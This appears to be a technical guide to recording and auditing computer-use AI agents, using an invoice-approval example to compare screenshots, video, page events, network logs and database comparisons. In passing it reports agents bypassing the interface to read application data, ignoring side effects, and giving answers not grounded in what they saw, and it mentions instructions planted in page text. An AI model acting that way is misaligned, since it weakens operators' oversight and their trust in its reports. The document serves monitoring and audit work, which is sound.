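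The benchmark's reference labels aren't perfect either. VeriCUA's verdict differed from the label on 81 of 814 runs, and the verdict of a second model, which was shown neither, matched VeriCUA's on 51 of those 81.

A separate WebArena comparison shows what happens when part of the recording is missing:

| Recording contains | Accuracy | Runs settled from the evidence | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
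| Screenshots and accessibility trees | 80.0% | 75% | 252,000 |
| Screenshots only | 80.0% | 33% | 234,000 |
| Accessibility trees only | 76.7% | 85% | 178,000 |

Without the trees, accuracy stays the same only because VeriCUA uses the quick verdict where evidence is missing. That may be acceptable for ranking agents, but in a dispute over an invoice, two-thirds of the verdicts would have no cited evidence to support them. Without the screenshots, VeriCUA settles more runs but gets more of them wrong.

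VeriCUA also used about 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per OSReward run, roughly ten times as many as the three simpler judges together. An operator could reserve it for payments, approvals and runs where a simpler judge gives an uncertain verdict. Access to the machine itself helps even more than a fuller recording. On a benchmark of Android tasks, VeriCUA settled 45% of runs by inspecting the phone's screen, and 82% when it could also read the phone's files and databases.

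## Recording formats: still images, video, page events and accessibility trees

The recording format limits what a reviewer can establish about a run. Most recorders store still images, video, page events, accessibility trees or browser debugging events, often in combination. For invoice 4471, each format would preserve only some of the evidence.

### Still images

The simplest recorders save an image after each action. Cua's *Computer Tracing API* documents an open-source tracer that works this way. After a click, the tracer saves an image such as `000002_after_left_click.png` and a text entry with the coordinates, time and image file name. Anyone can read the result with an image viewer and a text editor. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, presents its screenshots as a series that a reviewer steps through.

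Still images miss whatever appears only between two captures. If the portal displays "Amount differs from purchase order" for two seconds, the next screenshot may look normal. Stills also omit anything below the visible part of the page, and searching them for a word requires running text recognition first.

### Video

Video records what happens between still images. Steel, a browser host, captures the whole screen at 25 frames a second and stores it as an MP4 file, which ordinary video players can open. Browserbase instead captures an image of each tab through Chrome whenever the page visibly changes, so an unchanging page produces no new frames. It timestamps these images and later joins them into ten-second video segments. Each tab has its own video on a shared timeline, so a reviewer can check what happened in a background tab.

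These two methods capture different things. Steel used to rely on Chrome's capture function for its live view. Hussien's *Headful Sessions* reports that this function left out alerts, permission dialogs and other elements drawn by the operating system. Browserbase's *Session Recordings* (2026) describes the company's recordings as "pixel-accurate", but they also come from Chrome's capture function, so they probably omit the same elements.

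Recording video can also slow down the run. Kernel, a browser host, reports in *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* that it tried 1080p screens on machines without graphics processors. The browsers slowed down and the recordings lost frames, so Kernel fixed the screen size and capped the frame rate. Kernel also lets developers stop a recording before a sensitive step and start another afterwards. The log should mark this gap, or a reviewer may mistake the two videos for one complete record.

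A video contains no element names or field values. It can show the cursor over a button labelled "Approve", but not whether a transparent layer over it received the click. Compression usually removes fine detail, which matters when two amounts in small type differ by one digit.

### Page-event recordings

A page-event recording contains a description of the page and a list of changes to it. Most of the browser hosts that offer one use rrweb ("record and replay the web"), an open-source library whose recorder is a script that runs inside the page.

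The recording script first makes a full snapshot, a copy of the whole DOM in a text format. rrweb's *Serialization* explains that the script numbers every element and piece of text. It also copies details missing from the page's HTML, such as the current contents of a text field. It stores the rules from linked style sheets with the snapshot and replaces the page's own scripts with inactive placeholders.

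From then on, the browser notifies the recorder whenever the DOM changes. The recorder stores each change with a timestamp and the number of the element concerned, and does the same for clicks, scrolling and typed input. For the invoice, a simplified recording might read:

```
     0 ms   full snapshot   41: text box "Amount", value "1,200"
                            57: button "Approve"
                            63: text "Awaiting approval"
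 4,310 ms   click           41
10,870 ms   new value       41: "1020"
17,240 ms   click           57
18,420 ms   text change     63: "Approved"
```

To show the session, a player builds a page inside a frame from the snapshot and applies the changes at the recorded times. It doesn't run the portal's scripts or contact its server to approve anything. When the player reaches the last line, it only replaces the text of element 63.

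This format resolves several ambiguities in the raw click log. The two clicks landed on the same coordinates but have different element numbers, and the new value shows that 1020 replaced the old figure.

Each recorded change depends on the ones before it. If the recorder misses the event that added a warning to the page, the player cannot apply later changes to that warning, and the rebuilt page may stay wrong for the rest of the session. rrweb can take a new full snapshot after a set number of events or a set time, which should limit how long such errors last.

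### Why the rebuilt page may look different

Even a complete list of changes may not reproduce the screen, because some of what a user sees isn't in the DOM or isn't in the recording. With rrweb's usual settings, the main differences are these:

| On the screen | In the playback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A frame from another website, such as a card payment form | An empty frame | The recorder's script can't read a frame from another site |
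| A chart drawn on a canvas | A blank box | The drawing consists of pixels, not DOM elements |
| Text in a special font | Possibly a different font | The recorder doesn't collect the font itself |
| A photograph or scanned document | Possibly a missing or newer image | The recorder stores the image's address, not its content |
| A playing video | A video player without the picture | The recorder stores the element, not the media |
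| A system dialog or menu | Nothing | The operating system draws it outside the page |

If a substitute font has wider letters, a line may wrap and push the Approve button down. A click drawn at its original coordinates will then appear to miss the button, even though the element number shows that it hit.

Developers can close some of these gaps. To record a frame from another site, they must also run rrweb inside that frame. They can turn on canvas recording, but Sentry's *Session Replay Troubleshooting for Browser JavaScript* warns that the browser raises a security error if the canvas includes an image from another site without that site's permission. To show a recorded canvas, the rrweb player must also remove a security barrier around the rebuilt page.

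Browserbase used rrweb until January 2026 and found that large parts of some pages were missing from playback. It considered it a worse problem that some replays looked right at first glance but were wrong. It also reports that a replay could show current data, such as an updated weather widget, instead of the data from the session. Since rrweb disables the page's scripts, the newer content most likely comes from an image or other file that the player downloads again.

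Some websites don't allow the recorder to run. Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)* lists OpenTable and the Salesforce family as examples, and a company may well want an agent to work on sites like these.

### Accessibility trees

A recorder can save the accessibility tree as text at chosen moments. For the invoice page just before the second click, it might contain:

```
document "Invoice 4471"
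    text box "Amount", value "1,020"
    button "Approve"
    text "Awaiting approval"
```

A reviewer can read a snapshot of the accessibility tree as an outline, search it, or compare it with the next snapshot to find what changed. The files need no special player.

An accessibility tree contains no colours or pictures, and it often gives little idea of the layout. It can list a button that a pop-up window covered at the time. Like screenshots, snapshots of the tree can miss changes that happen between them.

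Two tools can also save different trees from the same page. Zendriver's *accessibility*, part of the reference for a browser automation library, shows that an entry can also include a description and a mark that tells assistive software to ignore it. Puppeteer, a library for controlling Chrome, filters the tree by default. An older copy of its code in Google's Cobalt project returns only the entries classed as interesting unless the developer asks for all of them. If the harness sends the model a filtered tree and the recorder saves a full one, a reviewer will see text that the model never received.

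### Browser debugging events

Programs control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which also powers the browser's developer tools. Liao writes in *Browser Run* that Puppeteer, Playwright and most agent frameworks are built on CDP. A recorder of this traffic can save mouse and keyboard commands, page loads, error messages, and server requests and responses. It stores these as text, which reviewers usually see as a table or timeline. Some services can export the network data as an HTTP Archive (HAR) file, a standard format that many developer tools can open. The network log is the best of these sources for finding effects that no image shows.

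Page events are precise but hard to read. *Why we built Agent Traces* (Wilson and Ryu, 2026) describes Steel's first action log, which contained only these events. It recorded a click as coordinates, without the target's name, and a typed word as one row per key.

Steel first tried to identify clicked elements by querying the browser after each click for the element at those coordinates. Under heavy use, the extra requests made the log fall behind and miss events. Steel now runs a script in the page that records the element as soon as the interaction happens. A harness that sends its own clicks avoids the problem by looking up the element before each click.

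Steel's new trace also merges raw events but keeps the originals. It combines two clicks on the same element within half a second into a double-click, so a reviewer may need the original events to see whether the agent clicked Approve twice.

### Steel's move to video and Cloudflare's choice of page events

Steel replaced rrweb playback with video to make replays more accurate. Hussien explains that if rrweb failed to capture an event correctly, the replay diverged from the session, and developers investigating a failure "couldn't trust what they saw in replays". Steel's *Past Sessions* now recommends video for all new sessions, and rrweb playback remains only for older ones.

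In April, Cloudflare's *Browser Run adds Live View, Human in the Loop, and Session Recordings* (2026) announced recordings based on rrweb, a few months after Browserbase had given it up. Cloudflare says it chose structured events because they are "lightweight and easy to inspect". A developer can process the events with a program, and the browser doesn't have to produce video while the agent works. However, Cloudflare warns that pages with live data or heavy animation can generate many events, which makes the recordings less lightweight.

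The two companies largely agree about the technical facts. Cloudflare's own list of limitations includes canvases, frames from other sites and video content. Cloudflare also masks the contents of every input field by default, so its recording of the invoice wouldn't show the corrected amount in the field. The recording would identify the Approve button, though, which a video might not.

Page events are often better for finding out why a script failed on an ordinary web form. Video of the whole display is much stronger evidence in a dispute over what was on the screen, because nobody has to rebuild the page. But Steel found that video alone wasn't enough to understand an agent's actions. After removing rrweb, the company had to add another script to the page to find out what the agent had clicked. Steel's *Agent Traces* links the list of actions to the video, so clicking on an action moves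 the video to the moment it happened.

### What five recorders store

The next table compares four commercial services with Cua's open-source tracer. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is the AWS service for running agents, and its browser has the recording feature described earlier. "Not listed" means the field doesn't appear in the documentation.

| | AgentCore | Browserbase | Cloudflare | Copilot Studio | Cua tracer |
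|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording starts | On request | By default | On request | By default | When the developer starts a trace |
| Image | Not listed as stored data | Video of up to 10 tabs | None | Screenshot for each step | Screenshot after key actions |
| Position | Click locations | In debugging events | In mouse events | Coordinates of each action | Coordinates of each call |
| Element acted on | Not listed separately | Not listed | Element number in the page events | Not listed | Not listed |
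| Page structure | DOM and its changes | On request, through Playwright | DOM and its changes | Not listed | Accessibility tree on request |
| Network | Requests and responses | Requests and responses | Requests and responses, with HAR export | Names of websites visited | Not listed |
| Reasoning text | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Reasoning messages | Custom notes only |
| User identity | Not listed in the recording | Only if the customer adds it | Not listed | User context, machine login and credentials used | Only if the developer adds it |

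The browser hosts record the page and its network traffic but not the agent's reasoning. Copilot Studio does record the reasoning, but it captures the page only as screenshots, without the network traffic. For the invoice, it could show the login and the model's explanation next to a screenshot and a pair of coordinates, but a reviewer would have to identify the button from the image.

The effects of some settings are less obvious than the table suggests. In Copilot Studio, an administrator can choose "Data without screenshots", but Microsoft notes that this affects only the advanced logs, so conversation transcripts still contain screenshots. Browserbase has separate switches for video and logs, so a customer who turns off only the video will keep the debugging events.

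The data AWS lists for its recordings are DOM changes and other events, stored in compressed text files, so the playback window it calls a video player presumably shows a rebuilt page. The live view is a picture of the browser streamed from AWS. Someone supervising the agent live may therefore see a different version of the page from someone who reviews the recording later.

For an audit, the harness, rather than the agent, should control the recording. In OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording*, a guide to an open-source agent kit, the agent follows its prompt and calls two tools to start and stop the rrweb recording. This is convenient for a demonstration, but part of the agent's work goes unrecorded if it omits the first call or makes the second too early.

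### What the model received

A screen recording shows what the computer displayed, but the model received only the observations that the harness sent. Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* nevertheless says that session replay and action logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did", and Hussien makes a similar claim about Steel's video.

A video usually shows more than the model saw. At 25 frames a second, it records about 160 frames during the average gap Xu measured between a screenshot and the resulting action, but the model had only the screenshot from the start. If the purchase-order warning appeared for two seconds during that gap, someone watching the video could conclude that the agent had ignored it, although the model never received an image of it. The video may also be sharper than the scaled-down screenshot, letting a reviewer read small print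 that the model could not.

In other cases the video shows less than the model received. If the harness also sent the page's text, the model may have read words that weren't visible on the screen, such as an instruction in white letters on a white background.

A page-event recording can show something different from the screenshot the model received. Suppose the invoice page displays the purchase order in a frame from the supplier's website. The screenshot includes the purchase order, but the playback shows an empty frame, so the agent seems to have approved the invoice without being able to check it. A drop-down menu drawn by the operating system can cause the opposite problem, because the page events may contain all its options even though the menu was missing from the screenshot.

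A tracer that saves screenshots may not save the ones the model received. Cua's tracer takes a screenshot after an action, but the agent can request its own in a separate call. If the page changes between the two, the screenshots will differ.

The harness needs to store every observation exactly as it sent it to the model, even when other recordings exist. This means saving images after any shrinking and compression, and the full text after any cuts the harness made to save space. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a service that records the inputs and outputs of each step by default, but an operator should check that these include the images themselves. The OpenHands example collects the model's messages separately from the page recording, so a reviewer needs shared times or identifiers to match them.

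An entry for the observation before the second invoice click could read:

```
observation        37
captured           14:03:07.12
image sent         observation-037.png, 1280 × 800
text sent          observation-037.txt
model request      request-037
video position     02:41.8
```

A reviewer can use this entry to judge the model's decision from the image and text it received, then go to the same point in the video to see what else was on the screen.

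## Effects that never appear on the screen

An agent clicks Approve, and a green tick appears beside invoice 4471. The post-action frame looks correct, but it doesn't show three other effects of the click. The server creates a payment order for 1,020 and emails the supplier. It also turns on automatic approval for this supplier's future invoices, because the form has a preselected box below the visible part of the page.

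An agent's action can cause changes that no captured frame shows, and the agent is unlikely to report them. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, checked some of its tasks for side effects and found that capable models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 prioritized visible completion and didn't monitor what else they changed. Some agents also bypassed the interface and used the browser's programming functions to read an application's internal data, which leaves no click to record.

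### Where the effects occur

| Place | Off-screen effects | How to record them | What the recorder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Cookies, stored data, downloads, clipboard contents, pages in background tabs | Debugging events, download records, copies of stored data from before and after | Control of the browser |
| Local machine | New or changed files, programs started | File and process monitoring | Administrator rights |
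| Site's server | Saved drafts, orders, changed permissions and settings | Network log, the application's audit log, comparison of server state | Control of the browser for the network log, the site's cooperation for the rest |
| Third parties | Emails, payments, data sent to trackers | Network log for trackers, otherwise the third party's records | The third party's cooperation for its records |

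The hardest effects to record are those that never pass through the agent's machine. When a web portal emails a supplier or sends a payment order to a bank, the message leaves from the portal's server, so the network log on the agent's machine doesn't contain it. The log does contain requests to trackers, because the browser sends those directly.

### A correct click with an unwanted consequence

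The instruction was to approve the invoice, so clicking Approve was right. The change to the supplier's settings came from a box the portal had already ticked.

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, studied this problem in web agents. In their example, a shop automatically adds a warranty to the cart. The user asked for the purchase, so the agent is right to check out, but it also buys the warranty. Preselected options, earlier consents and saved settings can have similar effects.

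The study tested agents on 471 configurations, each pairing a task with one or more deceptive features. Of these, 156 came from TrickyArena, a benchmark with shopping, news, music and health sites. The other 315 came from WebDecept, which combines 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. The benchmarks scored whether the agent completed the task separately from whether the deception succeeded. A "clean" completion is one with no unwanted outcome.

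| Test set | Runs | Unprotected agent: completed | Of these, clean | With Veer: completed | Of these, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one deception | 88 | 71 | 53 | 76 | 75 |
| TrickyArena, two to four | 68 | 45 | 26 | 49 | 46 |
| WebDecept | 315 | 150 | 90 | 129 | 129 |

The unprotected agent completed 266 tasks, but 97 of those runs also had an unwanted outcome. Pop-ups and banners fooled it in only 3 of 180 WebDecept runs, but when the site had put a donation in the cart, the donation went through in 37 of 45 runs.

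Veer, the defence that Yang and colleagues built, predicts what each proposed action would commit the user to and compares this with the original instruction. If it finds an extra commitment, it corrects the page, for example by unticking a box, and then lets the agent continue. Blocking the action instead reduced clean completions in the first row of the table from 75 to 44. The agent completed fewer WebDecept tasks with Veer than without it, but in 90 of the 315 runs the benchmark defined no safe way to finish.

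A recorder can use part of this method by saving the value of every form field just before the click, including fields outside the visible area. A page-event recording will often contain the ticked box already, but someone still has to look for it. This run would pass a checklist drawn from the instruction, like the one VeriCUA builds. Since nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, Rosset and colleagues recommend separately checking the whole run for unrequested ones. Their verifier works from screenshots, so it would probably miss the box too.

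Veer relies on information available in the browser, and Yang and colleagues exclude effects that depend entirely on hidden server state. If the portal turned on automatic approval after any first approval, with no checkbox for it on the page, the saved form fields wouldn't show the change.

### What the browser's records contain

A network log shows what the form sent. For the invoice, a simplified request might read:

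```
POST /invoices/4471/approve
amount                  1020
auto_approve_supplier   true
```

The last line shows the changed setting. The payment order and the email are missing because the server creates them after it receives the request.

Network traffic between a browser and a website is normally encrypted. Browser debugging events contain the readable version because the browser does the encrypting. A recorder elsewhere on the network has to decrypt the traffic, which usually requires installing a certificate on the agent's machine, and some programs reject it.

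The browser's log has gaps as well. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, notes in its protocol definition that a log entry may omit a request's body if it's too long. The recorder can fetch the body separately, but according to Chrome DevTools' *Network Domain*, the result leaves out files in a multipart request, the usual format for uploads. If the agent had attached a contract to the invoice, the log would show an upload without the contract. The server's reply can also be lost when the browser moves to a page that runs in a different process. The protocol reference hosted by React Native, a toolkit for building apps, lists an option, off by default, to keep replies in this case.

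Some sites install a service worker, a background script that can act as a proxy between the page and the network, according to Playwright's *Service Workers*. If network events go missing, Playwright suggests blocking service workers, though the site may then behave differently. Messages sent over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, appear as separate events that the recorder has to collect.

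Other changes inside the browser need their own records. For a download, Playwright can supply the web address, the file's location and its contents. Playwright saves the file in a temporary folder, so the operator should copy it before the session ends. A recorder can compare cookies from before and after an action, but Chrome's command for listing them returns only those for the current page and its frames unless the recorder names other addresses. If the agent copies the supplier's bank details, the network log may not show it, so the recorder has to read the clipboard.

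### Files and programs on the machine

A computer-use agent can also save files, run commands and install software. *TClone* (2026), a system for copying live desktops, points out that the agent often inherits the user's access, including browser cookies and access keys. A screenshot of a command window may show the command but not which files it changed.

Operating systems can record which programs started, which program launched each one, and which files they opened or wrote. Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, logs much of this on Windows, and Linux has a built-in audit system. Either one should run under an account the agent can't control, or the agent could switch it off. These logs usually show that a file changed but not what it contained before, so an operator who needs the earlier contents must keep a copy of the disk or selected folders.

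File monitoring is noisy because a browser constantly writes to its cache. But TClone's measurements suggest that normal activity is fairly narrow. People and agents used about a quarter of the available system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and a tiny fraction of the files. An operator could therefore record the calls and files each application normally uses and flag the exceptions. This would add little to the record of the invoice, but it would be useful if the agent had exported the payment list to a shared folder.

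### Joining a click to its requests

A reviewer who has both an action log and a network log still needs to know which requests the click caused. AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* shows them in separate tabs, for instance. Around the second invoice click, the combined log might read:

```
14:03:13.09   click    button "Approve"
14:03:13.10   POST     analytics.example/event
14:03:13.12   POST     portal/invoices/4471/approve
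14:03:13.40   GET      portal/notifications
14:03:13.98   reply    200 to the approval request
14:03:14.01   GET      portal/invoices/4471
```

The simplest method is a **time window**, which attributes every request made soon after a click to that click. Datadog's *Tracking User Actions* describes a monitoring product that counts the requests and errors for each click by watching the page activity that follows. According to Datadog's *Monitoring Page Performance*, the window ends when the page has had no requests in progress, newly loaded files or DOM changes for 100 milliseconds.

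This rule would include the routine request for notifications, and constant traffic could keep the window open, just as it can keep a recorder waiting for a page to become idle. Datadog lets developers exclude the addresses responsible for such traffic. A recorder that uses a window can also assign a request to the wrong action. If the harness had run the typing and the click as a batch, the portal might have saved the draft with the new amount just after the click, and the save would have looked like a result of clicking Approve.

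An **initiator chain** uses the browser's record of what started each request. Chromium's protocol distinguishes requests started by the page's HTML, by a script, or by another request. For a script, it can also list the functions that were running, if the recorder has turned on the debugger part of the protocol. The approval request might lead back to a function called `onApproveClick`, and the request for notifications to a timer. This is much better evidence than timing, but many sites shorten their function names to single letters, and the chain can break when a script waits for something before sending the request.

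A **shared request identifier** can link a click to the server's record of its effects. OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for tracing activity through software, has a module that records clicks in a web application. If the module and the request-tracing code are set up to work together, the click and its requests share a trace ID. The browser sends this ID to the server in a value called `traceparent`, and the server can log it alongside the payment order.

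The site's developers have to add this code, so an agent's operator can't rely on it for other companies' websites. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, explains that a request starts a separate trace if the browser loses track of the click that led to it. An extra library, Zone.js, helps with some of these cases. The `traceparent` value also contains a flag that shows whether the system sampled the trace. Many systems keep only a sample of traces to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but could leave a disputed approval without a trace.

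Background traffic makes false matches common. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as placing orders and submitting applications. It blocked the final request of each task so that no order went through. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 61 browser tool calls per run, while the browser sent a median of 710 requests.

Keeping only the types of request that normally change data doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 such requests, excluding the final ones. Tracking and advertising made up 57.1%, and another 41.5% were checks by content delivery networks or ordinary reads sent in the same format as changes. Only 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment", and none completed an irreversible step of the task.

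One agent was still typing a street address when its run ended, but the shop's page had already sent a checkout request with empty address, city and phone fields. That request wrongly triggered the check for a final order. A recorder should compare each request's contents with the agent's action. It should also label background requests instead of deleting them, because some have off-screen effects of their own, such as one that sent a supplier's name to a tracker.

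### The application's audit log

Many business applications keep a history of changes. The portal's might contain:

```
14:03:13.61   m.khan    invoice 4471        awaiting approval → approved
14:03:13.64   system    payment order 882   created, 1,020
14:03:13.66   m.khan    supplier settings   automatic approval: off → on
14:03:13.90   system    email to supplier   queued
```

This log records all three hidden effects and the old value of the setting, which the company needs to reverse the change. However, the entries appear under the employee's login or as "system", so the company has to link them to the agent by matching times or a shared identifier.

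The operator also needs access to the application's logs. A customer of a payments portal, for example, may see an invoice's history but not the administrator's log of changed settings. An application logs only what its developers chose to include. Many applications record changes but not who viewed a page, so an agent that opened 200 supplier records and copied their bank details might leave no entry in the log.

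### Comparing server state before and after

An operator who can read the application's data can compare it from before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use business software, does this for each database table:

```
inserted = rows after − rows before
deleted  = rows before − rows after
updated  = rows with the same key but different contents
```

The key is the row's permanent identifier. If the comparison didn't match rows by key, approving invoice 4471 would look like deleting one invoice and creating another. For the invoice run, the comparison should find a new payment order, an updated invoice and an updated supplier setting. It would find the email only if the portal stores its outgoing messages.

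The comparison can find effects nobody thought to check for, as long as it covers the right data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state of a business system with an expected one in 507 test cases, and detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) also compares user roles, access rights, settings and rules for how long data is kept. The researchers never accepted the agent's report as evidence, and before the experiment they damaged each type of database to make sure the comparison would detect the damage.

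A comparison can produce false differences. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that two lists of database changes may differ in order or contain redundant updates even though the final rows are the same. Its method sorts the rows before comparing their hashes (short fingerprints of the contents). On a live portal, the bigger problem is that colleagues and scheduled jobs change data during the run, and a comparison doesn't identify who made each change. The comparison also misses a setting the agent switched on and then off again.

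A grader can also change the data it checks. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes one that reset the database, carried out the correct solution for comparison and left those changes in place. If the database's state was the only reason the agent failed, a second check would pass it. Giving the comparison program read-only access to the original data avoids this problem.

Few outside companies will give an operator a copy of their database. The operator may still be able to export the invoice, payment list and supplier settings before and after the run, which would be enough to find the changed default.

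### What the agent's side cannot settle

A request in the network log proves that the browser tried to send something, but not that the server committed the change. One ClawBench agent decided that both items in its DoorDash order were correct and went on to checkout. Zhang and colleagues blocked the request it sent, but the request couldn't have placed an order anyway because it lacked the cart's identifier.

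The server's reply helps, but it often leaves the result open:

- If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the request may or may not have succeeded, as Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains.
- A reply with code 500 reports a server error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to treat the outcome as unknown, because the server may already have made changes.
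- Code 202 means the server has accepted the request for later processing. RFC 9110, the standard that defines these codes, calls this reply "intentionally noncommittal", and the server may never act on the request.
- Code 200 normally means success, but some applications return it with an error message in the body.

If the portal returns an error after creating the payment order, the agent may click Approve again. The supplier could then receive 1,020 twice unless the portal detects the repeated request.

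A green tick is weak evidence that an action succeeded, because some pages show success before the server has replied. Reloading the page gives better evidence, but even a fresh page can be wrong. *EnvOS* (2026), a system for testing computer-use agents, includes a case in which a database row changed but every page served afterwards showed the old value, and all of the system's checks missed it.

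The portal's stored data is the best evidence for the approval and the supplier's setting, but the payment and the email depend on other companies. The portal can list payment order 882 as sent even though the bank later rejects it, and the email as sent even though the supplier's mail server refused it. To find out whether the payment and the email went through, the company has to check its bank statement and ask its mail provider for the delivery record.

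## Working out which screen content influenced a decision

Suppose the page for invoice 4471 had also shown the warning "Amount differs from purchase order" and, below it, a note from the supplier saying "Difference agreed with purchasing". The company's standing instructions tell the agent to ask a person whenever it sees such a warning. The agent clicked Approve anyway, and the company wants to know whether the supplier's note was the reason.

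"The agent approved because of the note" combines four claims, each of which needs different evidence:

| Claim | Meaning for the note | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Served | The portal sent it to the browser | Server log, network log or page-event recording |
| Delivered | The harness included it in the model's input | The request exactly as the harness sent it |
| Used | The model drew on it when choosing an action | Something in the output that only the note explains |
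| Decisive | The model would have acted differently without it | Repeated runs with and without the note |

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The server sends a note that is below the visible part of the page, but a screenshot doesn't show it to the model. The model can also use a note and still make the choice it would have made without it.

### Served, delivered and used

*EnvOS* keeps separate logs of the pages an application served and the observations the model received. In its experiments, a value changes in the application's database after the agent has seen it, and the agent must then make a decision that depends on that value.

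In the clinic task, the agent uses mail, a calendar and a booking portal to choose and confirm an appointment. The location of a session changes without any announcement, though the agent can reopen the page that lists it. Claude Opus 5 attempted the same 16 bookings with three versions of the review screen:

| Review screen | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to check the session, with a link | 2 of 16 |
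| The same reminder and link, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

With the reminder alone, the agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs. Showing the location changed the outcome, but the experiment doesn't establish why. The location may have exposed a contradiction with the earlier location, caught the model's attention, or saved some of the 48 actions the agent was allowed.

The insurance task gives better evidence of what the model used, because the agent has to enter a number. It must approve the claimed amount minus the deductible, up to the policy's limit. In one claim, the amount after the deductible was 3,931.22, and the limit rose from 1,400 to 3,575 after the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 approved 1,400, which almost certainly came from the old limit. In another claim, the limit fell from 6,725 to 1,700, and Sonnet approved 3,856.18, the whole amount after the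 deductible. An agent using the old limit would have entered that figure, but so would an agent that ignored the limit altogether.

Sonnet 5 succeeded on 1 of 10 claims when the approval screen showed nothing extra, and on 9 of 10 when it showed the current policy. This difference was significant in the preregistered test, but not after correction for all twelve tests in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 0 to 5. Opus 5 succeeded on all ten claims either way, because it reopened the policy page itself. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they referred to the limit "as it stands when you approve".

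According to the log of served pages, the portal served no policy page after the limit changed in any of Sonnet's nine failures, so the model never received the new limit. A reviewer with only the database and the approved amount could easily conclude that the model had seen the new limit and disregarded it. In the Claude runs, at least 22 seconds passed between the change and the approval, so the page hadn't changed in the few seconds between a screenshot and a click.

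It can also be uncertain whether the model received the screen content. The harness put the page's text directly into the request, but the Claude models had to open each screenshot with a file-reading tool. The log has a record of Opus opening the screenshot at all 357 steps of the insurance runs, but of Sonnet doing so at only 217 of 297. At the other 80 steps, Sonnet may not have looked at the image the harness offered.

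The researchers also checked whether their system would notice a false record. They altered copies of stored runs, for example so that the change appeared to happen before the agent had seen the old value. On 26 corrupted records designed by a model that knew only the rules, the system caught 24, gave no verdict on two and accepted none as clean. An agent built on Gemini produced a harder set of 39. The system caught 25 of these and accepted 12 as clean, while simple log checks caught four. It also rejected three of that set's 16 valid records. (The researchers dispute 19 of the set's expected verdicts.)

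In a third set, the system missed 4 of 18 corruptions. In two of those four, the run counted as valid even though the promised notice or review information had never reached the model. An operator should therefore check separately that the content was delivered, by searching for it in the stored request.

### Answers that the screen does not support

When an agent researches a question on the web, a reviewer can check whether the pages it visited support its answer. In *EVIDENT*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 220 tasks on real websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. For each task, people listed the facts an agent would need to see. For a request to find compact furniture for occasional guests, the list included evidence that the item could serve as a bed and would suit a small room.

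A judge model gave each run three marks of 0 or 1, using the screenshots as its evidence:

```
s = 1   if the answer completes the task
e = 1   if the screenshots contain all the required facts
g = 1   if the screenshots support the answer's main claims

task success rate       = average of s
evidence success rate   = average of s × e
grounded success rate   = average of s × e × g
```

Each rate adds a condition to the one before, so it can't be higher. The three commercial models, tested in May 2026, scored as follows:

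| Model | Language | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | English | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| | Korean | 81.3% | 70.7% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | English | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| | Korean | 74.0% | 42.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | English | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |
| | Korean | 56.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |

Across both languages, 12.7% of Gemini's runs ended in an answer that looked successful even though the agent had not seen all the required evidence. In another 21.8%, the agent had seen the evidence but its answer went beyond it. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini runs that the judge placed in the first group, and all three found evidence missing in 25 of them.

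In one example, a user with no technical background asked for a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the front page for two steps, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum in detail. The agent never opened the course page, and the front page showed the certificate's name but didn't describe its curriculum or indicate that it suited beginners.

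The recommendation may still have been right. A low grounded success rate shows that agents often answer without checking, and an answer from memory lowers the rate even if it is correct. A high rate doesn't prove that the model took its answers from the page, because the screenshots may contain facts it already knew. The evidence is much stronger for something like today's price, which the model could hardly have known in advance. Telling Gemini not to rely on its own knowledge didn't help, and its grounded success rate in English fell to 48.6%.

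Nam and colleagues also found a better way to judge long recordings. Their judge first extracts the text and notable visual details from each screenshot, then compares the answer with this extract. It agreed with people on 89–97% of runs, depending on their length, compared with 58–72% when the same model received the images directly. Extraction can lose evidence, so a reviewer also needs the original images. In one case, the extract left out a detail in a product photo that supported the answer.

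### Rebuilding what the model received

The newest screenshot is only part of the model's input. For the request that led to the Approve click, a complete record might contain:

```
request            037
model              exact version name
settings           reasoning effort, sampling settings
instructions       system instructions and tool definitions, full text
image              observation-037.png, 1280 × 800, as sent
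page text          observation-037.txt, first 3,000 of 11,420 characters
earlier images     034–036 included, 001–033 removed
summary            harness's summary of steps 1–33, full text
```

**The image** must be the resized one, in which the supplier's note may be too small to read.

**The page text** may contain planted instructions that never appear in a video of the screen. It can also omit content that the portal served. The EnvOS harness sends at most 3,000 characters of each page, so it would leave out a note past that limit.

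**Earlier steps** often reach the model in shortened form. In EnvOS, each request contains the current page, the recent actions and short notes that the model wrote to itself, each up to 300 characters. A policy limit from several steps earlier may appear only in one of these notes. Other harnesses replace old steps with a summary. If a summary wrongly states that the agent has checked the purchase order, the model may approve the invoice as a result, and nothing on the screen will explain the decision.

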